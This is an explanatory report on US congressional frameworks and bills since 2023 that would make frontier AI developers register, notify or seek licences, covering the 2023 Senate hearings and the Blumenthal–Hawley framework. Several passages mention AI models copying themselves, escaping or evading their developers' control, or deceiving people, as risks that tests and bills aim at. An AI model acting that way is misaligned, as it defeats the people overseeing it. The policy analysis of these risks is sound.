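# Registration of frontier AI models in US congressional frameworks and bills since 2023

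## Registration, notification and licensing, and how a bill becomes law

Since 2023, members of the US Congress from both parties and both chambers have proposed that companies building the most capable AI models register with a federal body, notify it before they train or release a model, or get its permission first. As of 6 December 2026, none of these proposals is law. Some were never written as legal text, one lapsed 15 days after its introduction, and the newest are only days old.

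*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's 24 authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have to follow the rules. The definition deliberately says "could" because many of the practices the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The authors admit that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. Most of the bills avoid this problem by using a number, the amount of computation used to train the model.

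An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model becomes good at its task, usually starting with predicting the next piece of a text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A company can calculate that total in advance from the number of its chips and the length of the training run, so a rule based on compute can apply before the model exists. Several of the bills apply only above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would need nearly four months to do that many.

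Weights also matter to lawmakers because anyone who has them, and enough computers, can run the model without the company that made it. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, Anderljung and colleagues write, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Nobody can recall these copies. Thieves can also take weights before a company releases a model. Rules that take effect only after deployment (when a company makes a model available to outsiders or publishes its weights) may therefore come too late, which is a large part of the case for acting earlier.

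### Four steps of rising government power

Suppose a company called Larkspur plans to start training a frontier model in March and release it in October. Congress could require registration, notification, pre-deployment review or a licence, each of which would give the government more power over Larkspur than the one before.

Under registration, Larkspur files identifying information with a federal office and keeps it current. The filing includes its legal name, its address, a contact officer and perhaps a list of its models. Larkspur can carry on its work without waiting for approval, and the office has no power to refuse the registration. Larkspur risks a fine if it fails to file or files false information. Anderljung and colleagues consider registration and reporting basic building blocks of regulation because regulators who do not know the industry will aim their rules at the wrong targets.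 They also warn that adversaries would want to read the files, and advise agencies to collect only what they clearly need.

Notification concerns an event. In February Larkspur tells the office that a training run will start on 1 March, and in September it tells the office about the October release. The statute may add a waiting period, say 30 days between the notice and the release, but the notice alone does not give anyone the power to block the release. An official alarmed by the notice has to find that power in another statute or in a court, or else try to persuade the company.

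Under pre-deployment review, Larkspur submits the model, or its own test results, in August and waits while others check the model for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers may be government staff, for instance at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The reviewer may also be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence to judge a developer's risk controls. If the findings are serious enough, the agency can prohibit the release, normally through an order that gives reasons, which Larkspur can challenge in court.

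Under a licensing system, Larkspur may not release the model until the agency grants permission. A stricter version would also require permission before training begins in March. Larkspur applies with evidence that the model is safe and must wait for a decision, so the agency can block it simply by not deciding. Anderljung and colleagues contrast this with ordinary enforcement, in which an authority penalizes a company after it has broken a rule. They note that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require prior permission. Even so, they think licences are probably justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

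A review can be hard to distinguish from a licence. The difference depends on what happens if the agency doesn't act by its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, the agency has a power to block, but if the developer must still wait for approval, the requirement is a licence, whatever the statute calls it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) makes much the same distinction among the three newest proposals. It says all three would let the government block dangerous models, but it describes only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, with approval required before release.

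The word "registration" can also mislead. A company whose shares trade on a US exchange registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can revoke the registration. Anderljung and colleagues note that revocation effectively ends public trading in the stock. Registration works as a licence when an agency can refuse or withdraw it and the business is unlawful without it. Readers can check for this in any of these bills by finding the clause on refusal, which may be far from the title.

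### From framework to statute

Members of Congress often publish their ideas well before they have a bill. A legislative framework is a statement of principles for a future bill. It has no legal text or legal standing, and neither chamber can pass it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published one in September 2023, and Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published another in April 2024. Journalists use the word more loosely. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) uses "framework" for the Great American AI Act, although its sponsors had released the full bill text.

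An outline is similar to a framework but more detailed, and a bill usually follows it. The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that three House members released on 19 November 2026. One of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The text followed on 2 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

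That text is a discussion draft, which is bill text that sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. The Great American AI Act was also a discussion draft when it came out on 4 June 2026. Representative Lori Trahan asked workers, researchers and the public for input in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because of its sweeping preemption (the displacement of state laws by a federal one). On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, puts the original draft at 269 pages and calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for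 Congress on any subject.

A bill has to define terms that a framework can leave open, such as "severe risks." The definitions in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user. They exclude the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Lawyers could dispute what "materially" means, but a court can apply the term.

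A bill formally starts when a member introduces it. Any member can do this alone, so introduction is little evidence of support. The bill receives a number, beginning with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and the presiding officer refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subject. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, H.R.9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced.

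Most bills end in committee, usually without being voted down. The committee chair, a member of the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing or a markup. A markup is the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In practice, the chair does not have to schedule either one or give a reason for declining. The chair may oppose the bill, prefer a rival version, be following the party leadership's wishes or have a full calendar.

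Bypassing a committee chair is difficult. House rules let a majority of the committee force a meeting on a particular bill, but that takes votes from the chair's own party. A discharge petition can pull a bill out of a House committee after 30 legislative days if 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign it, but majority-party members who sign are defying their own leaders. In the Senate, the majority leader can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote, so sponsors need the leader's support to use this route. Sponsors who don't chair a committee therefore depend on someone who does. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes Trahan and her Republican partner Jay Obernolte as prominent members of an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, but neither had a leadership role on the committee that received their bill. Committee chairs will change when Democrats take control of Congress in January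 2027.

A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, where the full chamber debates and votes. In the House, the majority leadership controls that time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026 and were still waiting for the House floor on 17 September. In the Senate, most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Senate can move faster by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

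The other chamber must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it, though two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, shows AI bills at each of these stages as of 3 August 2026. The DEFIANCE Act, on sexually explicit digital forgeries, had passed the Senate in January but not yet the House. The KIDS Act, a package that includes rules for chatbots, had passed the House in June but not yet the Senate. The only law it lists as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours and does not deal with model registration.

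A bill must complete all of these steps within a single two-year Congress. Each Congress begins on 3 January of an odd-numbered year, and when it ends every unfinished bill lapses, including any that one chamber has already passed. A sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce the text under a new number, and it goes back to committee. S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, had only 15 days before its Congress ended on 3 January 2025. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, dates its introduction to 19 December 2024. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026 in a release that Targeted News Service also carried, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Frameworks and discussion drafts do not lapse, because they were never formally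 before Congress, and their sponsors can take them up again in the next Congress.

### The main proposals, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Stage reached by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), Josh Hawley (R-MO) | Framework |
| April 2024 | Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | Sens. Angus King (I-ME), Jerry Moran (R-KS), Jack Reed (D-RI), Mitt Romney (R-UT) | Framework |
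| 19 December 2024 | S.5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Sen. Romney, with Sens. Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan (D-NH) | Introduced; lapsed January 2025 |
| September 2025 | S.2938, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced; referred to a Senate committee |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Lori Trahan (D-MA), Scott Franklin (R-FL), Suhas Subramanyam (D-VA), Erin Houchin (R-IN), Scott Peters (D-CA) | Discussion draft |
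| 23 July 2026 | H.R.9925, FRONTIER Act | The same six representatives | Introduced; referred to two House committees; Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| 2 December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) | Discussion draft |
| 3 December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D-CA) | Introduced |

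## The 2023 Senate hearings on an AI licensing agency

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework grew out of hearings in the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They held their first AI hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Blumenthal opened it by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and read by other software in a clone of his voice. Two of the three witnesses asked for a federal agency that could license AI models.

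### Three proposals on 16 May

In his opening statement, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested licensing and testing requirements for both the development and the release of models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Under such a rule, Larkspur might need permission in March, before training, and again in October, before release. Altman's written statement, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, mentioned registration as an alternative to licensing. No senator asked him which he meant.

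Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that AI needed an agency that could likewise issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specific rules, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape from the developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

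Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computation that went into a model, though it would have to change, and might fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. That would be more accurate but harder to write, and it would be difficult to apply to a licence to train, because a model's abilities can't be tested before it is trained.

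Altman wanted the licences mainly for future systems. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that they were needed because of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work), not because of what models could do in 2023. By that reasoning, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not have needed one. The proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first, but that does not mean Altman was insincere. Gary Marcus, who sat beside him, told the senators that Altman's fears looked genuine up close.

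Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and often criticized the industry, also backed a licence, but he based the requirement on the number of people a product would reach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he wanted a safety review before a company offered a product to about 100 million people. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale. To get a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case showing outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could order them withdrawn. Marcus would have exempted research and even deployment to a million or ten million people, since problems might show up at that scale while there was still time to act.

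Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. Someone outside OpenAI had built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. He thought an external agency should seek assurance about the cybersecurity risks before such a product was released. Auto-GPT also illustrates a problem with licensing by audience size or by model, because a small developer can add risky abilities to a model that a large company has already released.

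Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, an approach she called precision regulation. She argued that AI is a tool with many purposes and that the risk arises from its use in society. The strictest rules would apply where AI could do people the most harm, such as in elections, and companies would have to assess the effects of high-risk systems and disclose how they performed. Existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want the creation of a new agency to delay action on present harms.

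When Graham pressed Montgomery on whether Congress should create an agency, she said she didn't think so, but allowed that some tools might need a licence. Hirono identified a deeper weakness in Montgomery's approach. A rule that sorts systems by use is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery later softened her position, saying yes when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized, nimble agency alongside existing regulators.

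Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators for regulation. Altman and other industry leaders later turned against licensing, but at the hearing, the witnesses supported it more than some of the senators did. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, was convinced that Congress could not keep pace with technology and needed an agency that could. Kennedy told Marcus that an FDA-style review was a good, specific answer, but that he was not sure he agreed with it.

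### The July witnesses and the case from catastrophic risk

By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the previous Friday, and he called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable. The witnesses were more worried about weapons and loss of control than the May panel had been, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

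Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for auditing and for a requirement that new models pass safety tests before public release. Third parties and national security experts in government would run some of the tests. He based this proposal on a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity specialists. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the study found that AI tools could already supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that they might supply all of it within two or three years. This was a judgement about the pace of progress, and he gave no figures from the study in his spoken testimony.

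Amodei proposed that no model be released until it passed tests. This comes close to a licence, though he did not ask for one by name, and he described the purpose as prior restraint. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, and he did not say who would declare that a model had passed or what would happen if that body never decided. He was firmer about the timing, and wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

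Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose research helped create modern deep learning, asked for licences for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm. He also wanted the government to allow independent audits and restrict systems with unacceptable risks. Bengio had recently shortened his estimate of when AI might reach human-level intelligence from decades or centuries to possibly a few years, and he feared losing control of systems beyond that level. He told the subcommittee that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He did not explain to the senators how he arrived at this number, so it is best read as a measure of his confidence in regulation.

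Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he supported third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He expected AI to eventually account for most US economic output and thought it needed an overall regulator. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he describes his research as a search for ways to keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than people. At the hearing, he emphasized compulsory recalls most. If a system defamed a real person or helped terrorists build biological weapons, for example, the company would have to take it off the market until it could show that this would never happen again.

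Russell's argument for recalls was partly about money. He estimated that start-ups pursuing general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, around ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He argued that no agency could match that spending, but the threat of a recall could redirect some of it, because a company that did not understand its own system might go out of business. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, liked the idea but had seen many consumers ignore recalls, and wanted someone to enforce them.

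A lighter duty to report failures met no resistance. Blumenthal noted that aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents, whereas an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no obligation to tell anyone. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether they favoured a reporting requirement, and Amodei did not think it would hold back innovation.

### Objections in the room

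In May, Hawley argued against creating an agency. He said industries usually end up controlling the Washington regulators meant to watch them, and had done so for a hundred years. He preferred that Congress create a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can last a decade or more, and that nobody knew which laws covered some of the new harms, such as mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a $100 billion suit would change a company's behaviour long before any verdict.

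Marcus had already raised the risk of capture. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Marcus warned of rules that look like action, change nothing and burden small companies so heavily that only big ones survive, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. In July, Blumenthal suggested combining the two positions by having an agency regulate and letting private lawsuits act as a check if industry captured it. The witnesses nodded at this too. But the answer is incomplete. A court can compensate people after an agency has approved a dangerous product, but compensation would do little to remedy a pandemic, and it would not help a small company that could not afford the application.

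The main reply to concerns about small developers was the threshold for licensing. Altman wanted stricter rules for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and lighter ones for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects. Booker worried that so few companies would control the technology. Altman conceded that this carried dangers, but said a small number of leading developers would also be easier to monitor. Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies get bigger, and thought Congress should also look at antitrust law.

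Blumenthal and Hawley, who had written to Meta about LLaMA, asked their July witnesses what should happen when a large company publishes its model's weights, a question that a threshold does not settle. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Amodei said that a company running its own model can monitor it, change it and cut off abusive users, but loses these powers once the weights are public. He saw limited risk in the open models of 2023 and real benefits in small and medium-sized ones, but he worried about future large models. Bengio, a lifelong advocate of open source, wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and have them evaluated before release. He also suggested that governments could stop further releases of large pretrained models, since very few companies could make them.

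These proposals could have restricted small developers who only built on large models that others had published. Meta, the company most affected, did not testify in May or July. Stability AI, which had openly released an image generator, submitted a letter for the record of the May hearing.

Even senators who favoured an agency worried that the government lacked expertise. Blumenthal said in May that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists. Montgomery's plan to rely on existing regulators faced a similar problem. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told her that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need, and she agreed. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new system. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other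 people, which would have given a company that the agency supervised a say in its staffing.

Bengio argued that limited knowledge was a reason to have an agency. Congress could not predict which protections would be necessary in two or three years, so it should give the task to a body that could revise its rules. Amodei said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that without better measurement any approval would be a rubber stamp. He compared testing AI to judging, a few years after the invention of flight, whether an aircraft would crash, and recommended funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. This problem is especially serious for licensing, because an agency that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones will either approve nearly everything or hold up harmless products.

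Durbin also observed that a US agency could do nothing about systems developed abroad. Altman replied that the United States could set standards other countries would have to follow, because of its power over the companies and the supply of advanced chips. But he also said one danger of regulation was that it might slow American companies while China moved faster. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month before the July hearing, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from China and that its developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. His assessment was of China in 2023, so it could not support a permanent rule.

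### What the senators wrote down

Blumenthal read a list of standards on 25 July, before that day's witnesses spoke. It included a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and testing by independent parties or, preferably, by the new regulator. The licence resembled what Altman and Marcus had requested in May, but the list included neither Altman's capability threshold nor Marcus's threshold of 100 million users. The limits on uses were closer to Montgomery's approach.

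Registration received far less attention than licensing. In the spoken testimony of May and July, it came up as a duty for AI developers only once, when Blumenthal referred in passing to a national oversight body "doing licensing and registration", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Nobody discussed what companies would file or why the body needed both functions. The September framework then combined the two duties by proposing that companies register with a licensing body. Hawley backed the framework less than four months after arguing that industries capture their regulators.

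The subcommittee held its third hearing on 12 September, days after the framework was released, so the witnesses were responding to a written proposal. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the framework as the focus of the hearing. Blumenthal had promised in his office's announcement, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that executives and experts would help shape the legislation.

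Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported the framework most warmly. America's Newspapers' *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* quotes his written testimony calling it "a strong and positive step" because it combined protection for the public with support for innovation. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that he also wanted the government to license companies that run cloud infrastructure, to ensure that AI models were deployed safely. This would have covered Microsoft's own data centres. He proposed a much weaker requirement for federal contractors, who would have to submit their own declaration to bid for government work.

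William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was closer to IBM's position. He accepted stricter licensing and certification for AI services in high-risk sectors, with lighter rules elsewhere, and argued that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. If so, requiring a US licence to train models would move the work abroad, not stop it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the debate relied too much on procedure. He said audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, but companies could reduce them to box-ticking. He wanted Congress to require companies to be loyal to the people whose data and trust they depend on, and to ban some uses of AI outright. Kennedy predicted that Congress would take small steps instead of reaching a comprehensive legislative deal.

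A week later, on 19 September, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight held a hearing on AI as a threat to national security. Maggie Hassan chaired the subcommittee, and Mitt Romney was its senior Republican. Both later sponsored S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose findings cite the hearing as part of the bill's basis.

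## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework: registering with a licensing body

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), the law firm Covington's blog. The framework is one page long and has five headings. Almost everything it says about licensing is in one five-sentence paragraph.

Hawley had come to support licensing three months earlier. On 7 June, three weeks after he argued against a new agency, he published five principles for AI legislation. The last was that companies working on generative AI models should need a licence (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, 2023). He did not say who would issue it. The September framework assigned licensing to an independent oversight body, which Kang described in the New York Times as a federal office (*2 Senators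 Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, 2023).

### The licensing paragraph, clause by clause

The text published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with the oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Only a handful of companies could build a model like GPT-4 in 2023, whereas a small firm can train a face-matching system on a few chips. The senators had in effect accepted both Altman's case for regulating the most capable models and Montgomery's case for regulating dangerous uses. They also went further than Altman, who had wanted licences mainly for future systems, by including GPT-4, which had already been on the market for six months.

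A licence would require developers to register information about their models and maintain four programmes: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (controls on the data they collect and train on) and the reporting of adverse incidents. The senators did not include a requirement that models pass the tests, although Altman and Amodei had both asked for one. Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier, could therefore run a thorough testing programme, discover that its model helps people to make pathogens, and still meet the licence conditions as written.

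The oversight body could audit companies that apply for licences. Read literally, this excludes companies that already have a licence and those that never applied. The senators probably did not intend that limit, since a regulator that could not audit companies after licensing them would be of little use, but the drafters of a bill would have had to fix the wording. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. Both senators had been attorneys general of their states.

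The body would also monitor and report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, to limit industry capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they supervise. These rules partly answered Hawley's objection in May by addressing officials who hope for a job in the industry, but they did not address Marcus's worry about the burden on small companies.

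### Registration as a condition of the licence

The framework's paragraph on registration describes a licensing system, although its opening sentence uses the verb "register". The senators used the word for two things: a company registers with the body, and it also registers information about each of its models. Filing that information is a licence requirement, alongside the four programmes. Larkspur could file every detail about its model on time and still have no licence because it had not set up incident reporting. The senators did not offer a lighter tier for companies that only needed to file.

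Blumenthal did not treat the distinction between registration and licensing as important. In a speech on AI in health care that December, he described the framework's central principle as "oversight, licensing registration, call it whatever you want", according to WSHU's *Blumenthal cautions growth of AI in health care at CT forum* (2023). He was speaking loosely to an audience of non-lawyers, so the phrase is weak evidence of what he would have put in a bill. His call in the same speech for an expert body "much like the FDA" is more useful, because a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug and cannot simply notify the agency.

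The oversight body would also run a public database, which the senators listed separately under transparency. Consumers and researchers could use it to look up information about AI models and systems, including significant incidents and harmful failures. The senators did not say whether the database would draw on the licence filings. If it did, competitors and the foreign adversaries that Anderljung and colleagues had warned about could read at least part of Larkspur's filings. A bill would have needed to separate public from confidential information before a company could know what it was agreeing to disclose.

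### What the senators left undefined

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Blumenthal said on 12 September that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework to get comments, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The framework was only one page long, but the details it left out would have determined how much power the licensing body had and which companies it affected.

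The biggest omission is a threshold for registration. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example but didn't specify an amount of training compute, a list of dangerous capabilities, or a minimum company size or number of users. A start-up with a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not have told whether it had to register. The example also dates quickly, because a model that only equalled GPT-4 would have been near the frontier in 2023 but far behind it by 2026. If Congress had fixed the standard at GPT-4's level, the licensing body would have spent more and more of its time on ordinary products. Registration based on high-risk uses is also difficult because the developer may not control how its model is used. A company that sells a general image-recognition model might not know that a customer is using it on people's faces.

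It is also unclear whether the licence would cover the company, each model or each training run. If it covered the company, Larkspur could apply once and then train new models for as long as it maintained its programmes. If it covered each model, Larkspur would need to submit a new application for the October release, and perhaps for every later update. A licence for each training run would be the most restrictive, since Larkspur could not start training in March without it. The wording suggests a company licence, because companies seek licences and maintain programmes, but the duty to register information about models suggests a licence for each model.

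Supporters and reporters filled this gap differently. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators wanted to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described licences for the models themselves. Daniel Colson, who ran the Institute for AI Policy, praised "licensing requirements for training and deployment", according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. Colson may have been right about what the senators wanted, but the framework does not mention a licence to train. A company planning a training run in late 2023 could not have relied on any of these interpretations.

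The senators set no deadline for the body to decide on an application. Larkspur might apply early enough for its October release and hear nothing until the following spring, paying idle staff while competitors launched. The senators also gave no transition period, so OpenAI could not have known whether it could keep selling GPT-4 while the body considered its application.

The framework also does not provide for appeals. Larkspur would probably have had some protection anyway, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, lets companies challenge final decisions in court and ask a judge to end an unreasonable delay. But a lawsuit can easily outlast a model's commercial life. A quick appeal to a panel inside the agency would help a developer more, and Congress would have to create it.

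Under the framework, companies could face enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits from the people affected when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other recognized harms. The senators named no penalty for a company that never registers, files false information or releases a model without a licence. They also did not say whether the body could revoke a licence, a power that both Graham and Altman had asked for in May.

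The framework contains nothing about models whose weights anyone can download, even though the senators had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak in June. Revoking a licence would not recall copies that thousands of people already had. Even a student working alone who downloaded the weights and trained the model further might count as its developer and need a licence. The question was still open a year later, when Blumenthal asked witnesses at a hearing on 17 September 2024 how to think about open source (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described a range between open and closed, in which a host can ask users for identification or proof of training before they download a model. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, wanted no exemptions for open weights.

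### The other four headings

Besides licensing, the senators proposed letting victims sue AI companies and denying AI the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and safety, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to notify the people affected and offer human review. The framework would also set strict limits on generative AI for children.

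### Reception

Microsoft's Brad Smith supported the licensing proposal but wrote in his testimony to the subcommittee that "a large variety of hugely important details" remained to be worked through. Researchers and advocates who liked the framework mostly tried to supply those details.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted companies to address. Without those definitions, a company might not know what it had to prove to get a licence, even if a clear threshold established that it needed one. CSET suggested starting from its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms that AI systems have caused. That would help most with facial recognition and other systems already in wide use, and less with frontier models, where the main fear is of disasters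 that have not happened yet.

Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023) contains the most detailed suggestions. The group wanted a bill that set specific criteria for which systems needed a licence and let the regulator adjust them. Like Altman, it thought any compute threshold would have to account for more efficient algorithms. A fast-track form would exempt models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for detecting fraud or forecasting demand. For the rest, the regulator would examine the developer's technical safeguards, its protection against theft, and the model's ability to write malware, design bioweapons, copy itself or deceive people. These proposals would have settled many of a developer's questions, but also narrowed the framework to a law about catastrophic risk.

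The group also wanted the government to keep a second register, of the specialized chips used to train large models. Anyone trading these chips would report each change of ownership, so that officials knew who could build a frontier model. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports an objection to AI licensing in general from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that catching unlicensed developers of frontier systems would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and doubted that China would follow the same rules. Tracking large stocks of chips would be much less intrusive than watching every programmer, but it would not find an unlicensed facial recognition company, which needs few chips. His surveillance objection is therefore strongest against the licensing of such companies, the part of the framework least related to frontier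 AI.

Anna Lenhart, a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, was glad that the senators had acted without waiting for a commission. But she told WIRED she was unsure that one licensing body could have enough expertise for technology used in cars, health care and housing. Her doubt, too, applies more to high-risk uses than to general-purpose models. An agency that licensed only a few frontier developers could hire a narrower range of specialists, though it would have to compete with those developers for staff.

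Other critics rejected licensing altogether. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* argued that licences, liability and audits would kill American innovation and hand the technology to China. It reasoned that people are bad at judging the risks and benefits of a new technology, so early rules tend to prevent imaginary harms and block real benefits. But the same poor judgment could also lead people to underestimate risks. The post responded to the Times report before the senators had released their full plan, and did not discuss any particular clause.

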